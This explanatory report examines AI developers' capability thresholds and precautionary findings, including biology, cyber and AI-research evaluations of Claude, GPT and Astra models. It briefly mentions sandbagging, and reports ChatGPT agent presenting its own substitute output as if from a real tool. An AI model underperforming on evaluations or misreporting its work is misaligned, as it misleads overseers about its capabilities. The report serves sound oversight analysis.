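# False positives and the credibility of AI capability thresholds

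## What is a capability threshold, and what does a precautionary finding claim?

A capability threshold is a written description of AI abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Developers of the most capable models publish their thresholds and the matching safeguards in policies known as frameworks. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind adopted a similar policy soon after. The thresholds concern abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or automating AI research.

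A precautionary finding is a developer's statement that it will treat a model as having reached a capability threshold because it cannot rule this out. Since 2025, developers have sometimes applied stronger safeguards on this basis, without showing that the model had reached the threshold. If such findings accumulate and nobody resolves them, outsiders may stop taking thresholds seriously, and developers may be tempted to rewrite the thresholds. To judge whether either has happened, we need to be clear about what a developer promises when it sets a threshold and what it claims when it makes a precautionary finding.

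### If a model can do X

Frameworks rest on the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Its developer could release it only in ways that reliably kept a determined user from getting the advice. The developer would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could strip out its refusals. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can agree to the same commitment. The sceptics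 can agree because they expect to have to do little beyond the testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for roughly this danger. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025. Some of these guard against misuse, including classifiers, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons material. Others protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but not from a state that specifically targets Anthropic.

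OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them "to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. In biology, a model is Critical if, for example, an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones.

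Companies revise these texts. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the first threshold almost word for word, but drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

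Both thresholds depend on a qualitative word, "significantly" in one and "meaningful" in the other, and neither specifies a test score. Someone therefore has to judge from the test results what an amateur with bad intentions could achieve. Anthropic specified its tests in advance until October 2024, when it stopped on the grounds that fixed tests can miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. OpenAI still sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but a group of its senior staff weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject.

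### Ruled out, shown, or neither

The evidence from an assessment can therefore rule the capability out, show that it is present, or do neither.

Anthropic's 2025 policy treated an uncertain result the same way as a demonstrated crossing. If testers could not establish that a model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". OpenAI's advisers could decide that a model had crossed the threshold, decide that it had not, or ask for more research. Their written options did not include treating an uncertain model as if it had crossed, although OpenAI did promise to start work on safeguards once a model looked likely to cross.

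In practice both companies have given the third answer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required those protections, and that it might remove them if the model turned out not to need them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it tightened its internal security on that basis. By September 1, OpenAI had said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". That is a confirmed finding, a developer's statement that the evidence shows a model has reached a threshold. A precautionary finding is resolved when it is later confirmed or withdrawn, and unresolved until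 then.

One reason to apply safeguards after a precautionary finding is the size of the possible loss. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for harms that would involve thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that are either immediate or impossible to remedy. A developer that waited for proof of a dangerous capability might not get it until an attack occurred.

Another reason is that tests tend to understate what a model can do. Users find better prompts and connect the model to better tools, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A model can also deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. A further reason is that safeguards take months to build, so the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer, in which the required response begins when tests suggest that the capability is near. A developer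 that uses a buffer has decided in advance to flag some models that are still below the threshold.

### Why the tests so often leave the question open

To settle the matter, researchers would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give half of them the model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, tell everyone to build and release a biological weapon, and count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment, but developers can approximate it, for instance by having volunteers do laboratory work of similar difficulty on a harmless stand-in. Such studies are expensive and slow.

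So most testing uses something deliberately easier than the real task, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be much use as an expert adviser, so failure is evidence that the capability is absent. Passing removes that reason for thinking the model safe, but gives little reason for thinking it dangerous. The model has cleared only one of the many hurdles between knowing some biology and getting a novice through months of laboratory work, and it may also have memorised similar questions during training.

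Rule-out evidence means test results strong enough to show that a model lacks a capability, and the 2025 policy set a demanding standard for it. Anthropic had to make the case that it had identified all the serious ways someone might use the model to cause harm. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that flaws in the tests had not caused poor scores. The testers had to use a version of the model without its safety training and try as hard as a realistic attacker would, with fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and specialised tools. They also had to forecast how much results might improve before the next round of testing.

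A developer can fall short of that standard for reasons that have little to do with the model. The tests may have been poorly designed, the testers may not have examined one route to a weapon, or the forecast may have been too uncertain. An outsider who hears only that a company "cannot rule out" a capability can't tell whether the model did alarmingly well or the testers ran out of time.

In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic warned that there might be a "substantial period" in which its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule the risk out. By February 2026 it considered that period to have arrived, at least in biology. Anthropic (2026) described this as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same results did not make a strong case that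 the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

### What would make a finding a false positive

A false positive is a finding that a capability may be present when the model lacks it. A miss is a failure to flag a capability the model has. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with high precision, meaning few of the flags are false positives, and high recall, meaning few misses. When tests are imperfect, a developer that demands more proof before raising a flag will get fewer false positives but miss more of the models that are dangerous.

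A precautionary finding that "we cannot rule it out" describes the developer's evidence, so it can be accurate even if the model is harmless. Calling the finding a false positive is a judgement about the model, and it can usually be made only later, with better evidence. That judgement doesn't imply that the developer was careless or dishonest. If the model was inside the buffer, the developer did what it had said it would do.

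(Anthropic also uses "false positives" for legitimate questions that its classifiers block by mistake. Those are errors about users' requests, and a developer can make plenty of them with a model that really is dangerous.)

People are likely to mistake a finding for a false positive when the capability is real but no harm has followed. A threshold describes what a model could help someone do. Whether anyone does it depends on who tries and how well the safeguards hold. A year without a biological attack is therefore weak evidence that a flagged model lacked the capability, since good safeguards would also prevent attacks. OpenAI makes the related point in its framework that significant safeguards may be needed against harms that have never occurred.

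In the other case, the developer is right about the capability but wrong about how much protection it calls for. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to survive and spread without human help, and reaching it would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that the ability, at the level it had originally described, did not need safeguards that strong, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. Had a model reached the original threshold, a finding to that effect would have been correct, but the safeguards required in response would have been a mistake.

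### A signal or an instruction

If every new leading model passes the quick tests, developers can't rule the capability out for any of them, and every release carries the same flag. Readers of the announcements then can't tell a model that could coach a terrorist through a weapons project from one that only has textbook knowledge. Developers also decide for themselves how much evidence is enough to rule a capability out, so the flag may reflect the testers' strictness as much as the model's ability.

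This matters more because thresholds are not purely internal. Anthropic had hoped that when it reached one, it could take its evidence to governments and other companies and urge them to act. In February 2026 it conceded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for such action, which is also the sceptic's complaint.

The best reply is that a flag is an instruction to take precautions, not a factual report. It resembles the rule to handle every gun as though it were loaded. Finding that a gun is empty, even fifty times, doesn't refute that rule. The rule is good as long as the precautions are a small burden compared with the accident they prevent. Anthropic made a similar argument when it activated ASL-3, saying its policy let it "err on the side of caution" and that starting early gave it time to develop and refine the protections before it needed them. It later reported that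 the safeguards had been feasible at reasonable cost, though it doubted this would remain true at higher levels.

The reply works best for the developer, which both raises the flag and carries out the instruction. It is less useful to a government or a rival company trying to decide whether anything has changed. It also assumes that people will keep following an instruction after it has seemed unnecessary many times, and that the developer won't change the instruction when following it becomes expensive. The sceptic assumes that everything gets flagged and stays flagged, but Astra's flag was resolved in less than four weeks.

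## What precautionary findings have AI developers made?

The first precautionary finding came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards against biological weapons that it was not sure the model needed. OpenAI made a similar finding about ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and another, about cyberattacks, in February 2026. Most findings since then concern newer models that kept a label first given to an older one, so they depend heavily on how good the evidence was in the early cases.

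### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had largely decided to use ASL-3 protections before it assessed Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to be released under ASL-2 protections in February 2025, but it had improved on some stand-in tests for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then chose to put the stronger protections on its next top model "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". The plan could still have changed if the tests had shown that Opus 4 needed protections stronger than ASL-3.

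The results are in the system card, the technical report that a developer publishes alongside a model. Most of the tests Anthropic describes in it were rule-out tests, meant to show that a model falls short of a threshold. Rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed a threshold, are much harder to run because they usually need human participants.

In the test closest to the real danger, Anthropic recruited outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

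The control group averaged 25%, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and participants with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 11 to 13 points. Anthropic calls the ratio of a group's score to the control group's score "uplift", and it was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Anthropic had estimated that uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, and that risk would stay acceptable at 2.8× or less.

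Opus 4's uplift was below Anthropic's line for acceptable risk, but the company declined to clear the model, saying the result was "sufficiently close" to the line. That seems reasonable given how rough the measurement was. If the control group's true average had been 20%, well within the margin of error, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant uplift of 3.15×. The trial was even less able to show that the model was dangerous, because with the control group at 25%, even a perfect set of plans would have produced uplift of only 4×, short of the 5× that Anthropic associated with significant risk. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error.

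The other biology tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's stated level | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-acquisition trial | 2.8× or less acceptable; 5× or more significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
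| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | A workable design that gets past several checks | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Not reached |

Opus 4 passed Anthropic's stated level on two of these tests. One was the first virology task, where the score came from the best of five attempts. The other was the virology questions with images, which were no longer informative because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them. On the weapons knowledge questions, Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

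Expert opinion seems to have mattered at least as much as the scores. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. They also found errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

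All of this evidence concerns biology, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes for AI safety. It left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency, which shares only high-level results with Anthropic, and Anthropic does not publish them. The classifiers it switched on for Opus 4 also screened only for biological weapons at first. The other new safeguards included rewards for outsiders who found ways around the classifiers, and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, to slow any attempt to steal them.

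Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4 and cleared it of needing ASL-3. Sonnet 4 gained less than Opus 4 in most of the tests, and Deloitte's experts judged it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, so the ASL-3 label did distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one at the time. But clearing Sonnet 4 also took some judgement. Its scores on both virology tasks fell in the middle range, where Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation, and the human trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the conclusion.

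Within weeks, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether tests like these reflect an amateur's real chances of building a weapon. Anthropic itself did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and it needed a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from uplift on paper.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was "still evaluating" whether the model needed ASL-3. It had left itself the option of removing the protections, but it set no date for an answer and did not say what result would be good enough. It has since retired the model.

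### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

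OpenAI's earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was a little better. OpenAI argued mainly that recent improvements, even if each looked minor by itself, could together push a model over the threshold. This is a sensible worry about any threshold that a developer approaches in small steps, but it makes the timing of the finding partly arbitrary, since much the same argument could have applied to the previous model or the next one.

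The tests showed only a small improvement. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On virology questions with images, it did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, it did better than four-fifths of experts with doctorates but worse than the experts' consensus answers.

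SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, found the clearest gains on tasks that depended on searching the scientific literature. It picked ten questions that required such searches from an extremely difficult biology set. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. ChatGPT agent also got partway through a task that involved obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control. In another task, it failed to install a biological design tool, wrote its own substitute and presented the output as though it had come from the real tool. Its behaviour apparently changed during SecureBio's testing, and it began answering quickly without its usual research. As a result, it scored below o3 on two sets of questions, and those scores were poor evidence that it lacked the capability.

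OpenAI also gave seven experts three to five hours each with a version of the model that would not refuse requests. The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. But OpenAI's threshold is about novices, and the experts thought a lack of practical skill would still hold novices back. They also warned that the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. They were most worried about a novice with resources and persistence. OpenAI could not say how often such a person would succeed, and the Future of Life Institute's comparison that month included no human trial by the company.

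Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated the reasoning version as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and repeated the sentence about lacking definitive evidence almost word for word. The later coding models GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex also kept the High label for biology, and OpenAI cited its treatment of "other recent models" as the reason.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, to leave time to prepare before a model reaches them. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had reached the one for CBRN weapons. These alerts are a public version of the buffer that the Carnegie Endowment primer recommended. Reporting that a model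 is close to a critical capability level is a weaker claim than saying the company cannot rule out that the model has reached it.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

By late 2025 Anthropic was having similar trouble with another threshold, for AI research, which a model would reach if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic feared that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing risk would fall behind.

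As with biology, Anthropic relied on rule-out tests that were easier than the real job, such as speeding up code, training small models and fixing software faults. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached the scores Anthropic had set in advance on several of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got top scores on most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule anything out.

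Anthropic (2026) reports that it surveyed 18 of its own researchers about Opus 4.5, including some of the model's heaviest users, and none thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job. It surveyed 16 about Opus 4.6, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They said the model had enough raw ability for the work but had trouble managing long tasks, adjusting to new information and keeping track of large bodies of code.

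These surveys are better evidence than they may sound, because the threshold is defined by a particular job at a particular company, and the people surveyed knew both the job and the model. But they were few, Anthropic chose them, and their employer had a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

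Anthropic said that neither model had crossed the threshold, but did what a crossing would have required anyway. The policy's two requirements were ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had in place, and a written case identifying the main risks from a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such a document, called a sabotage risk report, for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the first report under that promise, for Opus 4.6, on February 10, 2026.

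Anthropic said it did not know whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It said that Opus 4.6 had not, but still described its response as "a precautionary approach". An outsider who looked only at the safeguards could not have told the two cases apart. The response to Opus 4.6 took relatively little extra work, since it involved a report and security measures that were already running. It is harder to know whether Anthropic would have been as willing to take precautions if the threshold had required it to delay the release.

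Anthropic has since rewritten the AI research threshold and judged later models to be below the new version too. It tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, using engineering problems that its staff had solved. The model scored 55.8%, while Anthropic would expect 85% from a model that could substitute for its research staff. The evaluation group METR tested the model separately, and Anthropic described METR's results as consistent with its own.

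### The first High finding in cybersecurity

OpenAI had earlier judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be very capable in cybersecurity but below its High threshold, and predicted that its models would cross that threshold "in the near future". It repeated both statements for GPT-5.2-Codex.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule out that it was "capable enough". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the same day that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". His post, which more people probably saw than the card, made the precautionary finding sound like a confirmed one.

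The safeguards were the same either way. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use automatically, reserved some advanced abilities for vetted users, and used intelligence about attackers to help enforce its rules. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "assessed" earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High in cybersecurity, without warning that evidence was missing. That suggests OpenAI had become more confident in the label, though it doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in February.

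### How later models inherit a label

A new model can inherit its predecessor's safeguard level without a new investigation of whether it crosses the capability threshold. Anthropic's policy requires a full assessment only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, was not, and applied the same ASL-3 protections it had used for Opus 4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, Anthropic again could not "clearly rule out" the risks and again called its response precautionary and provisional.

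The next month, Anthropic did rule them out for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that scored below Sonnet 4 in most areas, and released it under ASL-2. The fifteen later releases covered in Anthropic's summaries up to October 2026 all have ASL-3 protections or their equivalent against chemical and biological misuse.

The last of these was Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to the small model that Anthropic had cleared a year earlier. Anthropic ran only automated tests on it, without experts or human participants, because it was not among the most advanced models. It scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 5, or better, so Anthropic gave it the same safeguards. Anthropic had chosen Sonnet 5's safeguards by comparing it with models such as Sonnet 4.6, which it had in turn compared with Opus 4.6. These comparisons may well be sound, since a model that matches a flagged model should be flagged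 too, but they cannot make the original finding more certain.

Anthropic's wording has also shifted back and forth. In June 2026 it wrote that it thought Sonnet 5 was "capable of significantly helping" people with basic technical backgrounds to produce known weapons, which reads like a confirmed finding. It also wrote that the biology and cybersecurity abilities of Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, exceeded the company's safety thresholds. Yet in its summaries for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the basic weapons threshold. That last statement also covers Opus 4, sixteen months after Anthropic began evaluating whether the model needed its safeguards.

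Anthropic has now made an arrangement in biology similar to the one for Opus 4.6. It concluded that Opus 5.5 did not cross its higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Expert testers found that the model struggled to come up with new ideas and made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice. Anthropic still gave the model broader safeguards than the basic threshold called for, restricting its help with biology research that could be used for good or harm.

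Developers took some of the strictest measures without a threshold finding. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners after the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic said the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no formal cybersecurity threshold when the company tested its 2025 models.

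### Two ways to count

The table lists the main entries in date order. It includes Opus 4.6 because of its safeguards, although Anthropic judged the model below the threshold.

| Model and date | Domain | Claim | Evidence | Safeguards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN weapons | Anthropic "could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities" | Mixed biology tests; 2.53× uplift | ASL-3 | Unresolved; model retired |
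| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology and chemistry, High | OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" | Small gains over o3; expert opinion | High safeguards | New models still carried the label in February 2026 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version), August 2025 | Biology and chemistry, High | OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" | Treated like ChatGPT agent | High safeguards | Same |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | CBRN weapons | Anthropic "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Modest gains over Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | Unresolved |
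| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI research | Anthropic judged it below the threshold | Staff survey; automated tests no longer useful | ASL-3 security; sabotage risk report | Later models also judged below a rewritten threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cybersecurity, High | OpenAI "cannot rule out the possibility" | No definitive evidence; OpenAI had predicted a crossing | Monitoring; vetted access | OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6-Sol as High |
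| Claude models, April to October 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic treats them as having the capability | Mostly comparison with earlier models | ASL-3 or equivalent | Unresolved |
| Astra, August 2026 | Cybersecurity, Critical | OpenAI "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Test results and expert assessments | Tighter internal security | Confirmed by September 1 |

Counting by model, AI developers have made at least 22 precautionary findings. Anthropic has applied the weapons safeguards to 16 Claude models, counting each pair of Fable and Mythos models once because the two share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. OpenAI treated at least five models as High in biology between July 2025 and February 2026, and Astra adds one more. The count is generous because it treats every inherited label as a finding, including a few that Anthropic worded more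 firmly.

Four precautionary findings marked the first time that a company applied a given threshold: those for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. Including the AI research case would bring the total to five, and adding Google DeepMind's two alerts would bring it to seven.

The larger number better reflects what customers and officials see, which is a similar notice with almost every release. The smaller number is more useful for judging how often developers are right, because the inherited labels are not independent. If Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4, it was probably wrong about Opus 4.1 too, and counting both would make one mistake look like two. But later models are more capable, so a label that was false for Opus 4 in May 2025 could be true for Opus 5.5.

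## Have any of these findings proved false?

OpenAI has resolved one precautionary finding, made in August 2026 about Astra and cyberattacks, and it turned out to be true. The findings about biological weapons are still unresolved. The earliest of them may have been false positives, because mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at best in the largest laboratory trial so far. But the trial was too small to establish that.

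### How OpenAI settled the question about Astra

OpenAI made the original finding in a hurry. On August 7, it wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days, and it called the tests preliminary.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws of every severity that the software's makers do not yet know about, in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

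Over the next few weeks, OpenAI collected better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, but some of them may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different old one from memory. So OpenAI tested it on 20 serious flaws made public after its training data ended. Astra turned these into working attacks far more often than GPT-5.6-Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

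OpenAI's staff also had Astra attack real software in a laboratory setting. They gave it the source code of a widely used browser and a widely used operating system, and supervised it for safety without offering any ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to escape the browser's protections and run its own code on the computer. The staff then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

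These results leave little doubt that Astra can break into some well-defended software by itself. It is still a matter of judgement whether it can break into "many" such systems, and the outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6-Sol, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could say that OpenAI confirmed the finding a little early, but it would be much harder to call it a false alarm.

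OpenAI was also judging its own finding. Confirming the finding committed the company to stricter safeguards and a slower release, which makes the confirmation more believable, although announcing an unusually powerful model is good publicity too.

OpenAI could settle the matter in 25 days mainly because testers can carry out a real cyberattack safely. They can attack an isolated copy of the browser the public uses, so they don't need an easier stand-in for the dangerous task. They don't need to recruit and train volunteers, and the model works for days without a break. They can also tell fairly easily whether an attack has worked, because the attacker's code either runs on the machine or doesn't.

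It helped that the answer was yes. A few working attacks can confirm a finding, but a few failed ones can't justify withdrawing it.

### Why biology is still open

In the same system card, OpenAI kept Astra's High label for biology and chemistry as a precaution. It wrote that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". OpenAI based the label partly on four sets of questions about laboratory work, for which it had chosen a level that would suggest High capability.

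| Questions about | OpenAI's level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because it trains its models to turn down some dangerous questions, and a refusal could hide real knowledge. This gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows, but it can also make a model look more capable just because OpenAI has trained it to refuse more often. Astra passed the test of practical know-how only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct.

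OpenAI is considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished procedures because they may have become too easy to be informative. Astra fell short on published procedures even after the adjustment. The virology questions are therefore the clearest pass, but answering them requires no lab work. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, recorded its highest scores yet on two sets of virology questions, but Astra did about the same as GPT-5.6-Sol on a third biology test and worse on a fourth.

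### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps people do the physical work comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, by Active Site, a research organisation based there. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had been brief or had involved ten people or fewer.

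The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

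The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

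AI users did somewhat better on smaller measures. In the AI group, 68.8% kept the cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also reached that standard about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

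The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% chance that AI helped at all.

This is weak evidence either way, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They could reasonably conclude that AI had not transformed what novices could do, but could not rule out a useful amount of help.

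### Does the trial show that the 2025 findings were wrong?

The trial is most relevant to Claude Opus 4, because participants could use it from the first day, with its classifiers switched off. They could also switch to Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's o3, so the results do not isolate the effect of any one model. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models, so the trial provides less evidence about OpenAI's first biology finding.

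The trial's 95% interval for uplift on a typical laboratory task is entirely below 2.8×, the most uplift Anthropic considered acceptable. This makes a false positive more plausible, but Anthropic's figure is based on grades for written plans, while the trial's is based on success rates at laboratory tasks.

A real attacker might also get more out of the models than the participants did. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic's threshold covers people with an undergraduate science degree, and many participants had less scientific training than that. On the other hand, the trial simplified the DNA work and didn't require participants to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or join all the steps, as an attacker would have to.

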